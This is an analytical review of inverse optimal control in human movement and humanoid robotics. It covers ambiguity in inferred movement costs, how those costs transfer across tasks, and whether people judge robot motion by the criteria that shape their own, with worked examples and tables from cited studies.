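When inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations, perfect behaviour alone can never rule out a reward that is zero everywhere, because that reward makes every policy optimal. Imperfect behaviour gives more information. In 2021 Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Łukasz Szpruch studied people or machines that choose better actions more often, as the maximum-entropy model assumes. They showed that complete knowledge of such behaviour in one environment still determines the reward only up to a potential-shaping term. Also observing behaviour under the same reward in a second environment with sufficiently different dynamics, or with a different discount factor, determines the reward up to a constant.

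A 2 kg mass on the rail would not be "sufficiently different" from the 1 kg mass to reveal c, because velocity would still be the rate of change of position.

### Collecting better data

Recording more data often fails to single out one cost. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi, 2026) considers someone who repeatedly makes the same decision, such as a patient recording a daily diet. When costs and limits are linear, the best decision is typically a corner of the set of allowed decisions, and a range of costs makes that corner the best. With 100 noisy observations instead of one, the guaranteed accuracy of the estimated decision is ten times better, but the range of compatible costs is exactly as wide as before. The paper therefore reports the whole range instead of a single cost, and movement science could usefully do the same.

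The same is true of the three reaches for a cup. Seeing the middling reach once shows that the weight on jerk is between 0.25 and 0.6, and seeing it a thousand times doesn't narrow that range. If the person sometimes makes the other reaches, however, the frequency of each reach does help determine the weight. Suppose the person makes the middling reach 50 per cent of the time, the smooth one 31 per cent and the thrifty one 19 per cent. Under the maximum-entropy model, the middling reach would then have a cost about 0.5 lower than the smooth one and about 1 lower than the thrifty one, and only equal weights of 0.5 fit both differences. Muscle noise would distort this estimate.

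A redundant target, such as the long bar in the experiment by Berret and colleagues, gives people more ways to succeed, so each choice rules out more possible cost weights. Suppose the cup can also be reached with jerk 5 and energy 8, or with jerk 7 and energy 6.4. Someone who still makes the middling reach must now have a jerk weight between 0.375 and 0.5, about a third of the original range. This remedy is inexpensive and disturbs people very little, but it can't separate costs that rise and fall together across all the available movements.

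Changing the dynamics can separate the candidate costs, for instance by adding a load or a force field that makes a smooth movement take more effort. Rebula and colleagues recommend varying the experiments in this way and checking whether the inferred weights agree across them. *3DIOC* (2024), which infers a quadratic cost directly from recorded inputs and outputs, gives a test of whether the data are rich enough. With m inputs and p outputs, the optimality conditions must supply ½(m² + m + p² + p) − 1 independent equations, or 12 for two torques and four measured outputs. Varying the dynamics is probably the most powerful remedy for recordings of movement, but it works only if people use the same cost in every condition and have had time to adapt. If the weights change with the load, pooling the conditions will produce average weights that don't describe any of them.

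A researcher collecting preferences can choose which clips to compare. Suppose weights (3, 0) and (1, 1) seem equally likely beforehand. If a viewer prefers clip B to clip A, the odds become 8 to 1 in favour of (3, 0). If the viewer prefers A, they become nearly 19 to 1 in favour of (1, 1). Either answer helps distinguish the two sets of weights, which no number of the earlier comparisons could do. An algorithm can search for such pairs of clips by finding those for which the remaining candidate rewards predict the most different preferences. But it needs a list of features or a varied set of candidate rewards to start from, and the most informative clips may look so odd that viewers judge them by some other standard. The robot must also be able to perform the clips. If its mechanics tie jerk closely to torque change, no clip will distinguish the effects of the two.

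Researchers can also get a unique answer by restricting the candidate costs or preferring costs with few terms. This is reasonable when independent evidence, such as measurements of metabolic energy, supports the restriction. Otherwise, the answer is unique only because of an assumption in the method, and readers who see only the final weights cannot tell that.

### Does it matter if the behaviour is the same?

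Ambiguity about the cost is harmless when costs that fit equally well also produce equally good movements. This is true for the mass on the rail, where the term 2cxv doesn't affect any movement between fixed endpoints, whatever the mass or the forces. An engineer who only wants to copy behaviour in the same task may not need the cost at all. Zhang and Ringh prove that their estimate of the feedback gain converges on the true one as data accumulate, even though the cost behind it stays ambiguous.

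Other ambiguities matter only when the task changes. Rouot and Lasserre describe a point inside a circle that has to reach the edge at a limited speed. Going straight outwards at full speed minimises the time taken, and it also minimises a cost that weights each moment by the squared distance from the centre. If the point instead has to travel between two places inside the circle, minimising time produces a straight line, whereas minimising the weighted cost generally produces a detour towards the centre.

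Learned rewards that agree on all the data can disagree once a robot is trained on one of them, even if the task stays the same. Training searches for whatever scores highest, so it pushes the robot away from the clips that people judged. Suppose a robot is trained with weights (3, 0), which agree with weights (1, 1) on all the data. Training would push it from clip A towards clip B, cutting jerk no matter how much effort that takes. If the viewers' true weights were (1, 1), 88 per cent of them would prefer the movement the robot started with.

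The objection also assumes that only the behaviour matters. Rebula and colleagues suggest that an inferred cost could show how an injury or illness changes a person's priorities in walking. A clinician who uses the cost's weights this way needs them to be right, but two patients' weights may differ only because the computer returned different but equivalent answers.

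## Does a cost inferred in one task hold in another?

Suppose someone has to slide a 1 kg mass 1 m along a frictionless rail in exactly 1 s, starting and finishing at rest. One candidate cost is squared acceleration, added up over the movement, and another is squared force. Force is mass times acceleration, so with a 1 kg mass the two costs are always equal and favour the same path:

x(t) = 3t² − 2t³

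The mass reaches the midpoint of its path halfway through the movement, when its speed peaks at 1.5 m/s. No recording of this task could show which cost the person minimises.

Now attach a spring with a stiffness of π² (about 9.87) newtons per metre, which pulls the mass back towards the start. Someone who minimises squared acceleration should move exactly as before, because that cost ignores how hard they have to push. For someone who minimises squared force, the best path becomes

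x(t) = sin(πt)/π − t cos(πt)

| With the spring | Minimising squared acceleration | Minimising squared force |
|---|---|---|
| Position at half time | 0.50 m | 0.32 m |
| Peak speed | 1.50 m/s, at 0.50 s | 1.82 m/s, at 0.65 s |
| Total squared acceleration | 12.0 | 18.7 |
| Total squared force | 24.5 | 19.7 |

Someone minimising force would stay near the start for longer, where the spring pulls only weakly, then move faster and let the spring do all the braking. Keeping to the old path would take 24 per cent more squared force. Someone who gave the two costs equal weight would be at about 0.43 m halfway through the movement time. Recordings of the original task alone would give a researcher no reason to prefer any of these predictions.

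A prediction could fail in the new task because the person's cost changed, because the researcher chose the wrong cost to begin with, or because the person is still moving out of habit. A correct prediction is therefore easier to interpret, but researchers have rarely looked for one. Oguz and colleagues note that even minimum jerk, minimum torque change and minimum variance have been verified only in specific settings.

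### Steering near a virtual cliff

In *An Examination of the Generalizability of Motor Costs* (2013), Berniker, O'Brien and colleagues inferred each person's cost in one setting and used it to predict that person's behavior in three others. Eight young adults pushed or pulled on a fixed handle to steer a dot up or down as it crossed a screen in about 1.7 seconds. The dot responded like an 80 kg mass. People scored 100 points for reaching a target halfway up the far side and lost points in proportion to the square of the distance they missed by.

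The points stayed the same throughout, but the conditions changed:

- Plain: only the person's own force moved the dot up or down.
- Cliff: whenever the dot was below the middle of the screen, an extra force of 65 newtons pulled it down. A dot that was not already moving up or down would fall 10 cm in half a second.
- Cliff with small jolts: random disturbances also shook the dot.
- Cliff with large jolts: the disturbances were 1.6 times as large.

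The target was level with the edge of the cliff, so people had to decide how much effort to put into keeping away from the edge before coming down to the target at the end.

The researchers inferred the costs from the plain condition alone. Their cost function summed the squares of the dot's position and velocity, the force on the handle, and that force's rate of change. They set the penalty for missing the target to match the points, which left six weights and a level of motor noise to fit for each person. Without further fitting, they then simulated 5,000 trials in each condition and compared these with the trials people performed once their behaviour had settled.

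| Average across people | Plain | Cliff | Small jolts | Large jolts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean height above the middle, people (cm) | 1.80 | 2.06 | 3.73 | 4.99 |
| Mean height, predicted (cm) | 1.65 | 2.19 | 5.33 | 6.69 |
| Peak upward force, people (N) | 2.2 | 1.6 | 26.2 | 31.9 |
| Peak upward force, predicted (N) | 2.5 | 3.4 | 17.0 | 26.1 |
| Peak downward force, people (N) | 7.2 | 12.1 | 49.9 | 59.5 |
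| Peak downward force, predicted (N) | 3.8 | 7.6 | 39.1 | 51.8 |

The inferred costs correctly predicted the main trends. With jolts, people steered higher and pushed much harder, as predicted. The average correlation between the predicted and actual height of the dot over time was at least 0.88 in every condition.

Neither result strongly supports these particular costs. Under almost any cost that rewards hitting the target and penalises effort, people should keep farther from a cliff when something is shaking them. Correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so a predicted path twice as high as the real one at every moment would still correlate perfectly with it. The sizes of the changes fit less well. With small jolts, the predicted average height was 43 per cent too high, and people used more force and stayed closer to the edge than predicted.

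Berniker and colleagues compared each person with that person's own model on four measures, making 32 comparisons in each condition. They found 19 significant differences in the plain condition, 25 with the cliff, 29 with small jolts and 27 with large ones. With so many real and simulated trials, even a small difference can be significant, so these counts do not measure how wrong the predictions were. But the 19 differences in the plain condition are a serious problem for the test, because the researchers had fitted the cost function there and it already described people imperfectly. Its errors in the other conditions are therefore poor evidence that people changed their costs.

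The researchers therefore concluded that they could not confirm or rule out that people kept a constant sense of effort. People might have needed more practice, although their behaviour had settled after about 100 trials. Their real costs might include higher powers, or products of two quantities such as position and force, terms the researchers had left out to avoid overfitting. People might also use different costs in different settings, or no cost at all. The experiment does show that a sum of squares, the form most studies use, was not accurate enough to decide between these possibilities.

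### How much people mind a miss

A simpler cost function has transferred better. Sensinger, Aleman-Zapata and Englehart (2015), in *Do Cost Functions for Tracking Error Generalize across Tasks*, excluded effort and studied only how the cost of an error grows with its size.

Their method uses lopsided noise, so that where people aim shows how steeply their cost rises with error. Suppose a cursor lands 1 cm below the aim point four times out of five and 4 cm above it the rest of the time. The average error is zero, so someone who minimises squared error should aim straight at the target. Someone who minimises plain distance should aim 1 cm above it, so that the cursor usually lands exactly on the target. If the cost is distance to the power 1.69, the best aim is about 0.4 cm above the target.

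Twenty-four people used electrical signals from their forearm muscles to make a cursor follow a slowly moving wave, while the computer added lopsided noise of varying shape. The inferred cost was proportional to the error raised to a power. This exponent was typically 1.69, and the middle half of the participants fell between 1.53 and 1.78. Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert had earlier found an exponent of 1.67 in a pointing task, where control was much steadier. Without added noise, people's typical errors were 30 to 45 times larger with the muscle signals than in the pointing task.

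A rival cost function, which levels off for large errors, fitted the new data about as well as the power function, so the new task alone could not distinguish the two. Comparing the tasks did, because the width parameter that sets where the rival function begins to level off was 2.0 cm in the pointing task and 17.3 cm in the new one. The pointing-task value would imply that people hardly care whether they miss by 10 cm or 15 cm.

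The agreement is between different groups of people, and both tasks were about accuracy. A simpler explanation is that people just corrected by a fixed fraction of the noise's spread. For a cost that is a power of the error, making the noise ten times wider makes the best correction ten times larger, so these people would appear to have the same exponent in both tasks even if they were not minimising any cost.

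### Heavier and faster arms

When behaviour changes with the conditions, each term's share of the total cost can change even if the weights do not. This can look like a change in people's priorities. In the spring example, if someone weighs squared acceleration and squared force equally, each contributes half of the total cost when there is no spring. With the same weights, adding the spring lowers acceleration's share to about 38 per cent because the task requires more force.

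*Adaptive use of interaction torque during arm reaching movement* describes a similar shift in real reaches. People pointed at a horizontal surface at three speeds, with and without a load on the forearm, and could touch the surface wherever they liked. They touched it closer to the body when they moved faster or carried the load. A cost combining joint smoothness, torque and energy reproduced the reaches. Smoothness contributed about 67 per cent of that cost on average, but its share fell at higher speeds and with the load, although the weights on the three terms stayed the same.

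In the same study, how well a cost performed also depended on which measurements it was used to predict. Smoothness alone predicted the hand's position almost as well as the composite did, with average errors of 6.2 and 5.5 cm. The two costs differed more on interaction torques, the turning forces that one part of the arm exerts on another as it moves. In people, these torques generally helped the movement, and they helped more as speed and load increased. The composite captured this, but smoothness alone often predicted that the torques would work against the movement. Its error on an index of how much the torques helped was about eight times the composite's.

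These results are compatible with one cost that holds across speeds and loads. However, the researchers inferred the weights from the movements they were trying to explain, so this was not a test like Berniker and colleagues'.

### One changing cost for fifteen people

Mehrdad and colleagues make the strongest case for a shared cost of reaching, but they let its weights change during the movement. They reanalysed Berret and colleagues' recordings of reaches to a vertical bar, using data from 15 people and all five starting postures. They allowed a new set of seven weights, one for each candidate cost, for every two samples of the recording. A reach sampled at 50 instants would have 25 sets, or 175 weights in all.

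They inferred these weights separately for each person and posture, then for each person across postures, and finally for everyone at once. They compared them with the fixed costs that Berret and colleagues had inferred for individuals. The table gives the average joint-angle error in degrees.

| Starting posture | Fixed, per person | Changing, per person and posture | Changing, per person | Changing, shared by all |
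|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.16 | 8.51 | 9.10 | 7.83 |
| 2 | 11.95 | 7.47 | 11.17 | 11.17 |
| 3 | 20.21 | 12.11 | 17.44 | 18.04 |
| 4 | 14.56 | 9.43 | 11.26 | 10.86 |
| 5 | 15.45 | 11.17 | 13.57 | 14.77 |
| Average of these rows | 15.67 | 9.74 | 12.51 | 12.53 |
| Overall error in the paper | 15.44 | 9.59 | 11.17 | 11.17 |

The last two overall figures, for the per-person and shared costs, look like a mistake. They are identical, even for each joint separately, and well below the average of their own rows, about 12.5. They also match the row for posture 5 in the paper's results for individual people and postures, so somebody may have copied that row by accident. The paper's headline improvement of 27.65 per cent follows from the figure of 11.17, whereas the posture rows give about 20 per cent.

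The main finding still holds after the correction. From every starting posture, a single cost that changes during the reach did better than each person's own fixed cost, though only narrowly from postures 2 and 5. On average, it also did as well as changing costs fitted to each person, which suggests that people follow a similar pattern during a reach. Joint acceleration has the most weight in that pattern, especially near the start and end, and torque change has some weight in the middle.

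The comparison with Berret and colleagues doesn't show how much of the improvement comes simply from having more weights, because the two teams also used different inference methods. An earlier paper on a subset of the same data, *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, provides better evidence. Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2025) used one method throughout and divided each reach into one, six or eight sections with separate weights. They fitted the weights to ten reaches from each posture by one person, then tested them on that person's other reaches and on another person's reaches.

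| Sections | Weights per posture | Error on fitted reaches (degrees) | Same person, new reaches | New person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 10.4 | 10.9 | 11.5 |
| 6 | 42 | 6.4 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| 8 | 56 | 5.6 | 7.0 | 8.2 |

Letting the weights change clearly improved predictions even for a person whose recordings were not used to fit them, so the extra flexibility did more than reproduce the original recordings. Going from six sections to eight improved the predictions for the original person but made them slightly worse for the new one. This may be an early sign of overfitting, but with only one new person it could also be chance. The 2026 analysis changed the weights much more often, every two samples. It used data from every person and posture to infer the shared cost, so it did not test that cost on anyone new.

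It did not test the cost in another task either, which matters because changing weights can make up for something missing from the model. Suppose a researcher records someone minimising squared force against the spring, but does not know about the spring and models the cost as squared acceleration alone. No fixed weight can explain why the mass is at 0.32 m when half the movement time has passed. A changing weight can reproduce the path exactly. It has to be very high at the start, fall to about six times its half-time value by 0.1 s, and vary by no more than about a quarter after half time. The researcher might conclude that the person particularly dislikes accelerating at the beginning. If the spring were removed, this cost would still predict 0.32 m at half time, but the mass would be at 0.50 m.

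Something similar could explain the high weight on acceleration near the end of a reach, which Mehrdad and colleagues interpret as a need to stop precisely. If so, a fixed cost that included the risk of missing might explain the same slowing without any change in the weights. Their seven candidates do not include accuracy, so their analysis cannot compare these explanations.

The reanalysis also gave a different result for energy, which was prominent in the costs Berret and colleagues inferred but had little influence here. Mehrdad and colleagues suggest that the difference may be partly due to how the weights were scaled in the earlier study. They add that many mixtures fit about equally badly when errors are as large as those of the fixed costs, so the earlier evidence for energy may be unreliable. The same doubt applies to their own shared cost for posture 3, where the average error is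 18 degrees.

A cost with a timetable is also harder to apply to a new task. If the person has to reach around an obstacle or pause halfway, the researcher must decide how to stretch the timetable without guidance from the original recordings. Mehrdad and colleagues name reaching in three dimensions as the next test.

### Weights within a jump and with skill

Changing priorities are more plausible in a movement with distinct phases, such as jumping to a target, where a person has to push off, place the feet and then absorb the landing. Researchers recorded 22 people making standing jumps and inferred the cost weights in overlapping windows of 0.2 seconds. The motion of the body's centre of mass had the most weight at takeoff and landing, and the distance of the feet from the target had the most in flight.

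Part of this pattern comes from physics. Jumpers cannot change the path of their centre of mass after leaving the ground, so the flight is weak evidence of how much they care about it. The weights also depended heavily on how the researchers scaled the costs. They used each cost's range during the flight, but when they tried its range during takeoff, landing or the whole jump instead, one cost usually received almost all the weight. They also inferred the weights by minimising the violation of optimality, a method that is sensitive to noise.

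The jumps fell into four groups, including stiff-legged landings and explosive takeoffs, with different patterns of weights. Most people's jumps belonged mainly to one group, and the groups did not correspond directly to skill. This suggests that even a cost that suits one person's jumps at several distances may not suit another person's.

Skill does seem to matter in watchmaking. *An inverse optimization approach to understand human acquisition of kinematic coordination* (Yao and Billard, 2020) compared ten first-year apprentices with five people who had more than two years' practice. Each had to insert a tiny spring into a watch, holding it steady with a stick in the left hand and pushing with tweezers in the right. The researchers inferred how much each person's arm posture favoured comfort, freedom of movement, and the ability to push in the required direction.

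| Right arm | Weight for novices | Weight for experts |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 26% | 47% |
| Freedom of movement | 39% | 39% |
| Pushing in the required direction | 35% | 14% |

The experts' arms were better placed for pushing than the novices', even though the weights could be read as showing that experts care less about being able to push. Experts had turned the watch so that the push was about 30 degrees from the direction in which the arm transmitted force best, compared with 70 degrees for novices. Novices may want comfort just as much but not know that turning the watch would provide it, in which case the weights would reflect knowledge as well as preference.

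The study compared different people instead of following the same people through training, and it analysed still postures, not movements. It gives some reason to expect that a cost inferred from beginners will predict experts poorly, but it cannot show that practice changes what a person wants.

### Motion priors for new gaits

Roboticists meet the same problem when they use recordings of one kind of movement to train a robot in another. In *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that an adversarial motion prior, which rewards a robot for moving like the recordings, should not have the same influence on every gait. They trained a pair of robot legs with 12 joints, using the prior for walking, goose-stepping and climbing stairs but not for running or jumping.

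The researchers reason that steady, repetitive gaits stay close to the available recordings, so the prior steers training away from erratic movements. Running and jumping may need larger and faster movements than the recordings contain, which the prior would penalise. The researchers therefore conclude that designers should weaken or remove the prior for highly dynamic movements.

All five gaits worked on the real robot, with estimated success rates of 95 per cent for walking, 97 for goose-stepping, 85 for stairs, 96 for running and 83 for jumping. The robot could therefore learn to run and jump without a prior, but these rates don't show that a prior would have made either gait worse. According to the abstract, the selective approach beat a uniform one on all five gaits, but the results compare goose-stepping with the prior to jumping without it, and include no gait trained both ways. For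 running, the researchers say only that a strong prior would probably have made the gait closer to a fast walk.

The strength of the prior may matter as much as whether the robot has one. The prior could add at most 0.06 to the reward at each step for walking, and at most 0.18 for goose-stepping. The running reward has a weight of 20 on keeping up the commanded speed, so a prior as weak as the one for walking might have made little difference.

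Another option is to train the motion prior on recordings of the movement that suits each situation. In *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors*, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to walk, run and get up after a fall, using a single clip of each. At higher commanded speeds, the prior drew its examples more often from the running clip and less often from the walking clip. If the robot tilted more than about 37 degrees, a separate discriminator trained on getting up took over. A real Unitree G1 followed speed commands of up to 3 m/s and got up from its front and back.

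This makes it less likely that priors are unsuitable for fast movement in general, but does not rule it out. Lu and colleagues report no comparison with a policy trained without a prior. They also say the robot, when running, took longer strides and spent less time with both feet on the ground. A running person never has both feet on the ground at once, so the gait may have been partly the fast walk that Wu and colleagues expected.

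*Humanoid Dodgeball* (2026) applies the same idea to an even more abrupt movement. The robot learns to dodge using 90 clips of people dodging, and four discriminators cover dodges to the left, right, front and back. In both projects, the engineers decide in advance which recordings apply to which situation, and the prior does not transfer from one movement to another.

Another approach is to change what the prior compares. In *ADP*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a prior from momentum, contact forces and similar quantities, and compared it with an ordinary adversarial motion prior on a walking humanoid that was being pushed. With the new prior, the strongest push the robot could withstand in 80 per cent of attempts was 16.7 per cent stronger, and the average recovery time was 47.9 per cent shorter.

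The result resembles the spring example, where the two costs agreed until an outside force acted on the mass. A prior that includes forces gives more information about how the robot should respond to a push. However, the reference movements for the new prior came from a trajectory optimiser, not people, so the improvement is evidence of better balance but not of more natural movement.

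## Do people judge motion by the criteria that shape their own?

A recording of someone's reach provides evidence about what they minimise while moving. Movement science can help predict their choice between two clips of a robot, which reflects what they like to see, only if those preferences are linked to what they minimise.

In the cup example, someone who gives jerk a weight of 0.2 and energy a weight of 0.8 makes the low-energy reach. If they judged clips by the same weights, then under the Bradley-Terry model they would prefer that reach to the smooth one 90 per cent of the time. If they noticed only jerk when watching, they would prefer the smooth one 99 per cent of the time, and a robot trained on those choices would learn the smooth reach, which they never make themselves.

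Some roboticists assume a link between how people move and how they judge motion. *Humanoid Factors* (2026), which proposes design principles for humanoids, argues that regularities in how people move have shaped what they find predictable in the motion of others. The best evidence for such a link concerns how fast a hand travels along a curve.

### Speed along a curve

People slow down in bends when they draw, following the rule v = K R^β, where v is speed, R is the radius of curvature, K is a constant and β is about one third. Researchers call this the two-thirds power law because the exponent is two thirds when the formula uses angular speed and curvature instead. *Biological kinematics*, a review of the law, lists the same pattern in walking, eye movements and tongue movements.

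Viviani and Stucchi (1992), in *Biological Movements Look Uniform*, tested whether the law also affects what people see. Viewers watched a spot of light travel around an ellipse and adjusted β until the speed looked constant. They chose values close to one third, at which the speed varied by more than 200 per cent. Constant speed looked very uneven to them, and seeing examples of it did not remove the illusion.

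The illusion might have nothing to do with how people move. An ellipse can also be a circle seen at an angle, like the rim of a tilted plate. If a spot goes round such a circle at constant speed, the viewer sees x = a cos ωt and y = b sin ωt, where a and b are half the ellipse's length and width and ω sets the pace. The apparent speed and the radius of curvature are then

- v = ω√(a² sin² ωt + b² cos² ωt)
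- R = v³/(ω³ab)

and so v = ω(ab)^(1/3) R^(1/3). That is exactly the power law, so a viewer who saw a tilted circle would be right to call the speed constant. Viviani and Stucchi concluded that this depth effect could not explain all of their results. Another possibility was that the eyes, which also obey the law, create the illusion as they follow the spot. Desperati and Stucchi (1995), in *Visual tuning to kinematics of biological motion*, found that it was largely independent of eye movements.

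Dayan, Inzelberg and Flash (2012), in *Altered Perceptual Sensitivity to Kinematic Invariants in Parkinson's Disease*, repeated the task with 12 Parkinson's patients and 10 healthy people of similar age. They varied the shape of the ellipse and the time the spot took to trace it. The table gives the average β of the motion that looked most uniform, where 0 means constant speed.

| Time per lap (s) | Narrow ellipse, healthy | Narrow ellipse, Parkinson's | Nearly round, healthy | Nearly round, Parkinson's |
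|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.339 | 0.226 | 0.108 | 0.065 |
| 3.85 | 0.249 | 0.167 | 0.087 | 0.038 |
| 6.8 | 0.225 | 0.131 | 0.016 | −0.065 |

The narrow ellipse was four times as long as it was wide. With the fastest lap, the spot moved about four times as fast along the flat sides as at the tips in the healthy participants' setting, and about 2.6 times as fast in the patients' setting.

The variation in the table's exponents is evidence for a link between perception and movement. Under the tilted-circle explanation, the exponent would be one third for every shape and duration. Instead, it moves closer to one third for faster movements and narrower ellipses, as it does in drawing, so perception appears to follow the details of the motor pattern as well as its general form.

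The difference between the groups also suggests that people judge motion by the criteria that shape their own. Earlier studies had found that patients' curved hand movements often lack the normal changes of speed, and here patients chose motion closer to constant speed. But Dayan and colleagues did not record how their participants drew, and Parkinson's disease also affects vision and timing. A stronger test would be to check whether the people who draw with the lowest exponents also choose the lowest ones. *Motor Control Adherence to the Two-thirds Power Law Differs in Autistic Development* suggests autistic people as another group to test.

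The law affects more than judgements of speed. According to earlier work cited in *Role of path information in visual perception of joint stiffness*, people find motion that follows the law more natural and anticipate it more accurately. They also control their physical contact with a robot better when the robot's speed follows it. A person's own movement can also directly affect perception. People perceive an arm shown as moving points of light better when it matches what their own arm is doing, and less well when the display is shifted in space or time.

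These findings don't identify which criterion viewers use to judge motion. Minimum jerk and minimum variance both predict the slowing, so a viewer who expects it could be using either or neither. People could also have learned the pattern from a lifetime of watching others move.

### Robots that move by a human cost

A more direct test is to infer a cost from human motion, give it to a robot and ask viewers what they think of the robot's motion. Hoogerwerf, Bharatheesha and Clever (2021) did this in a small experiment at Delft University of Technology, reported in *IOC based trajectory generation to increase human acceptance of robot motions*. They recorded four human reaches with two depth cameras and used a two-level search to find the weight of each term in the cost. The resulting cost gave weight to time, hand acceleration, energy and the geodesic cost, but none to joint jerk.

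Ten people then sat in front of YuMi, a robot whose arm has seven joints, and watched it move between four pairs of points. It moved between each pair in three ways: using the inferred cost, moving the hand in a straight line, and moving every joint steadily from its starting angle to its final angle. The last two are standard methods. The averages below are calculated from the published percentages, on scales from 1 to 5.

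| Method | Natural | Elegant | Relaxed | Surprised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line for the hand | 3.45 | 3.40 | 4.15 | 2.90 |
| Steady change of joint angles | 4.13 | 4.28 | 4.50 | 2.38 |
| Inferred human cost | 4.33 | 4.63 | 4.58 | 2.43 |

With the first two columns combined, viewers rated the motion from the human cost function as significantly more human-like than either alternative. On the two comfort scales, it was significantly better than the straight line but not the other alternative.

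Steady joint motion, which requires no human recordings or inferred cost function, already provided about three quarters of the improvement in naturalness over the straight line. Hoogerwerf and colleagues did not test a smooth motion with weights that weren't derived from people, such as minimum jerk or a deliberately wrong mix. Without that comparison, we can't tell from the ratings whether viewers responded to the human weights or to smoothness in general.

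A larger study used human demonstrations instead of a cost function. In *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations*, Kenan, Bremner and Giuliani (2026) had 22 people in Bristol trace letters on a touchscreen, which recorded position, timing and force. A program learned an averaged way of writing each letter from the 3,142 usable recordings. Another 21 people, in Paris, watched a simulated robot arm write the letters and rated them from 0 (like the original font) to 100 (like human writing). The average rating was 71.5, with a standard deviation of 22.6.

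The judges said that position and the order of the strokes had influenced them most, ahead of speed and force. This ranking may understate how much timing matters to viewers, because Kenan and colleagues had asked them to consider the finished letter as well as the movement, which favours shape. People may also be poor at reporting how speed affects their judgments, since Viviani and Stucchi's viewers failed to notice a threefold change in speed when it followed the power law.

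### Motion that passes for human

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked in *Towards Motion Turing Test* whether viewers can tell humanoids from people by movement alone. They collected 500 five-second clips of people and 500 of humanoids, about half real and half simulated. Software converted every clip into the same plain body model so that viewers could not identify robots by their metal shells or exposed joints. Thirty people rated all 1,000 clips from 0 (completely robotic) to 5 (indistinguishable from human motion).

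| Action | People | Real humanoids | Simulated humanoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dancing | 3.47 | 2.26 | 2.50 |
| Kicking a ball | 3.93 | 1.79 | 2.70 |
| Running | 3.73 | 1.47 | 2.45 |
| Boxing | 3.76 | 1.23 | 2.41 |
| Jumping | 4.43 | 1.20 | 1.97 |

Viewers clearly notice something in the pattern of movement that distinguishes most robots from people. This could be because they judge motion by the criteria that shape their own, but it could also be because human movement is more familiar, since everybody has seen far more people than robots run.

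Ratings of a humanoid robot in the same study also count against a close link. Viewers gave the motion of XPeng IRON, released in November 2025, an average score of 4.36, which is higher than the average for real people dancing, running or boxing. IRON uses motors instead of muscles, so a robot's motion can apparently look human without being shaped by the physical demands of a human body. The comparison is loose because IRON and the people were not scored on matched actions.

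In the second result, volunteers who deliberately imitated robots received scores that partly overlapped with those of the humanoids. In some pairs of dances, the person and the robot scored almost the same. The volunteers had human bodies and human movement criteria, but an unusual goal. Judges seem to compare motion with how people typically move, a standard that a person can deliberately fail to meet.

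The conversion to a body model may have affected the scores because its software was designed for people. Inspectors also discarded clips with jitter or impossible poses as tracking failures, though some of these clips may have shown real faults in the robots.

### When judges and metrics disagree

If people judged motion by something like minimum jerk, a computed jerk score should predict what they prefer. *Video Models are Excellent Motion Models* (Izadpanah, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) reports a case from November 2026 in which the score often did not. The paper compares Kimodo, which generates human motion directly, with a general video generator whose output was converted into a moving skeleton. In experiment A, both worked from a written description. In experiment B, Kimodo received five poses from the video-derived motion and filled in the rest. In experiment C, the video generator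 received five poses from Kimodo's motion.

Forty-three people compared the results as plain skeletal animations. In each cell with two numbers, the first is for the video-derived motion and the second for Kimodo.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged more natural (%) | 72 / 13 | 75 / 11 | 61 / 19 |
| Hand jerk (m/s³) | 185 / 96 | 232 / 151 | 119 / 81 |
| Foot jerk (m/s³) | 91 / 81 | 83 / 126 | 81 / 98 |
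| Foot sliding (cm/s) | 12.3 / 6.2 | 7.5 / 7.8 | 7.9 / 11.9 |
| Completed the requested action (%) | 86 / 38 | 84 / 63 | 86 / 63 |

In experiment A, people preferred the motion that had more jerk at the hands and feet and twice as much foot sliding. This may be because Kimodo often failed to perform the whole action (last row), and a figure that barely moves has little jerk. The result shows that low jerk is a poor measure of naturalness when the task is not fixed. People may still consider jerk when two movements achieve the same thing, which is the comparison that theories of human movement make.

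*HumanTracker* provides a fairer comparison, because all of its simulated robots were copying the same recorded movement. Agreement with the judges' choices was 72 per cent for jerk, 69 per cent for joint acceleration, 79 per cent for the timing of foot contacts and 84 per cent for the positions of key points on the body. Smoothness predicts preferences better than chance when the task is fixed, but several other measures do better. Even this may overstate how much people care about smoothness unprompted, because the judges were told to compare jitter first.

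Replacing people with another model does not solve the problem. In experiment B, a vision-language model rated 84 per cent of the comparisons with Kimodo as ties on naturalness. People rated 14 per cent as ties, although they saw far fewer clips.

### What a viewer cannot see

A video shows where a body goes but not the forces that take it there. Suppose two robot arms follow the same path at the same speeds, but every part of one is twice as heavy. The heavier arm needs twice the torque at each joint, so its squared torque is four times as large. If the arms look alike, the clips are identical, and viewers will be split evenly between them. Tensing opposing muscles can likewise add effort without changing the motion. A reward learned from such clips cannot reflect a preference about effort, however strongly people care about effort when they move.

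Force sometimes leaves visible traces, though they are not reliable enough to recover the force itself. The joint stiffness study mentioned above relies on people's ability to estimate a simulated arm's stiffness just by watching it. In *HumanTracker*, removing contact information from the learned score made it agree less with the judges, most clearly for rolling, kneeling and other movements near the ground. The judges had seen only videos, so the contact data must have helped the program detect faults that they could see in the videos.

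People can judge force if they feel it. *Human-Robot Handshaking* (2021), a review, describes a Turing test in which the participant holds a stylus and shakes hands with a partner they can't see. The force on the stylus is a weighted mix of forces from a human experimenter and a computer model. The researchers use participants' answers to calculate how human-like the model is. A variant compares the model with a human handshake with added noise. Researchers who compared these two tests with a plain choice between human and machine say that either should be more informative than the plain choice. A robot that will hand things to people or support their weight needs to be judged by feel, which videos don't allow.

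The camera angle can hide other parts of a movement. If a hand's path to a cup bulges 5 cm towards the camera, it can look almost straight, whereas an overhead camera would show the whole bulge. Viewers who see only the first angle may approve of a path that they would reject from above. Showing each movement from several angles would be an easy precaution.

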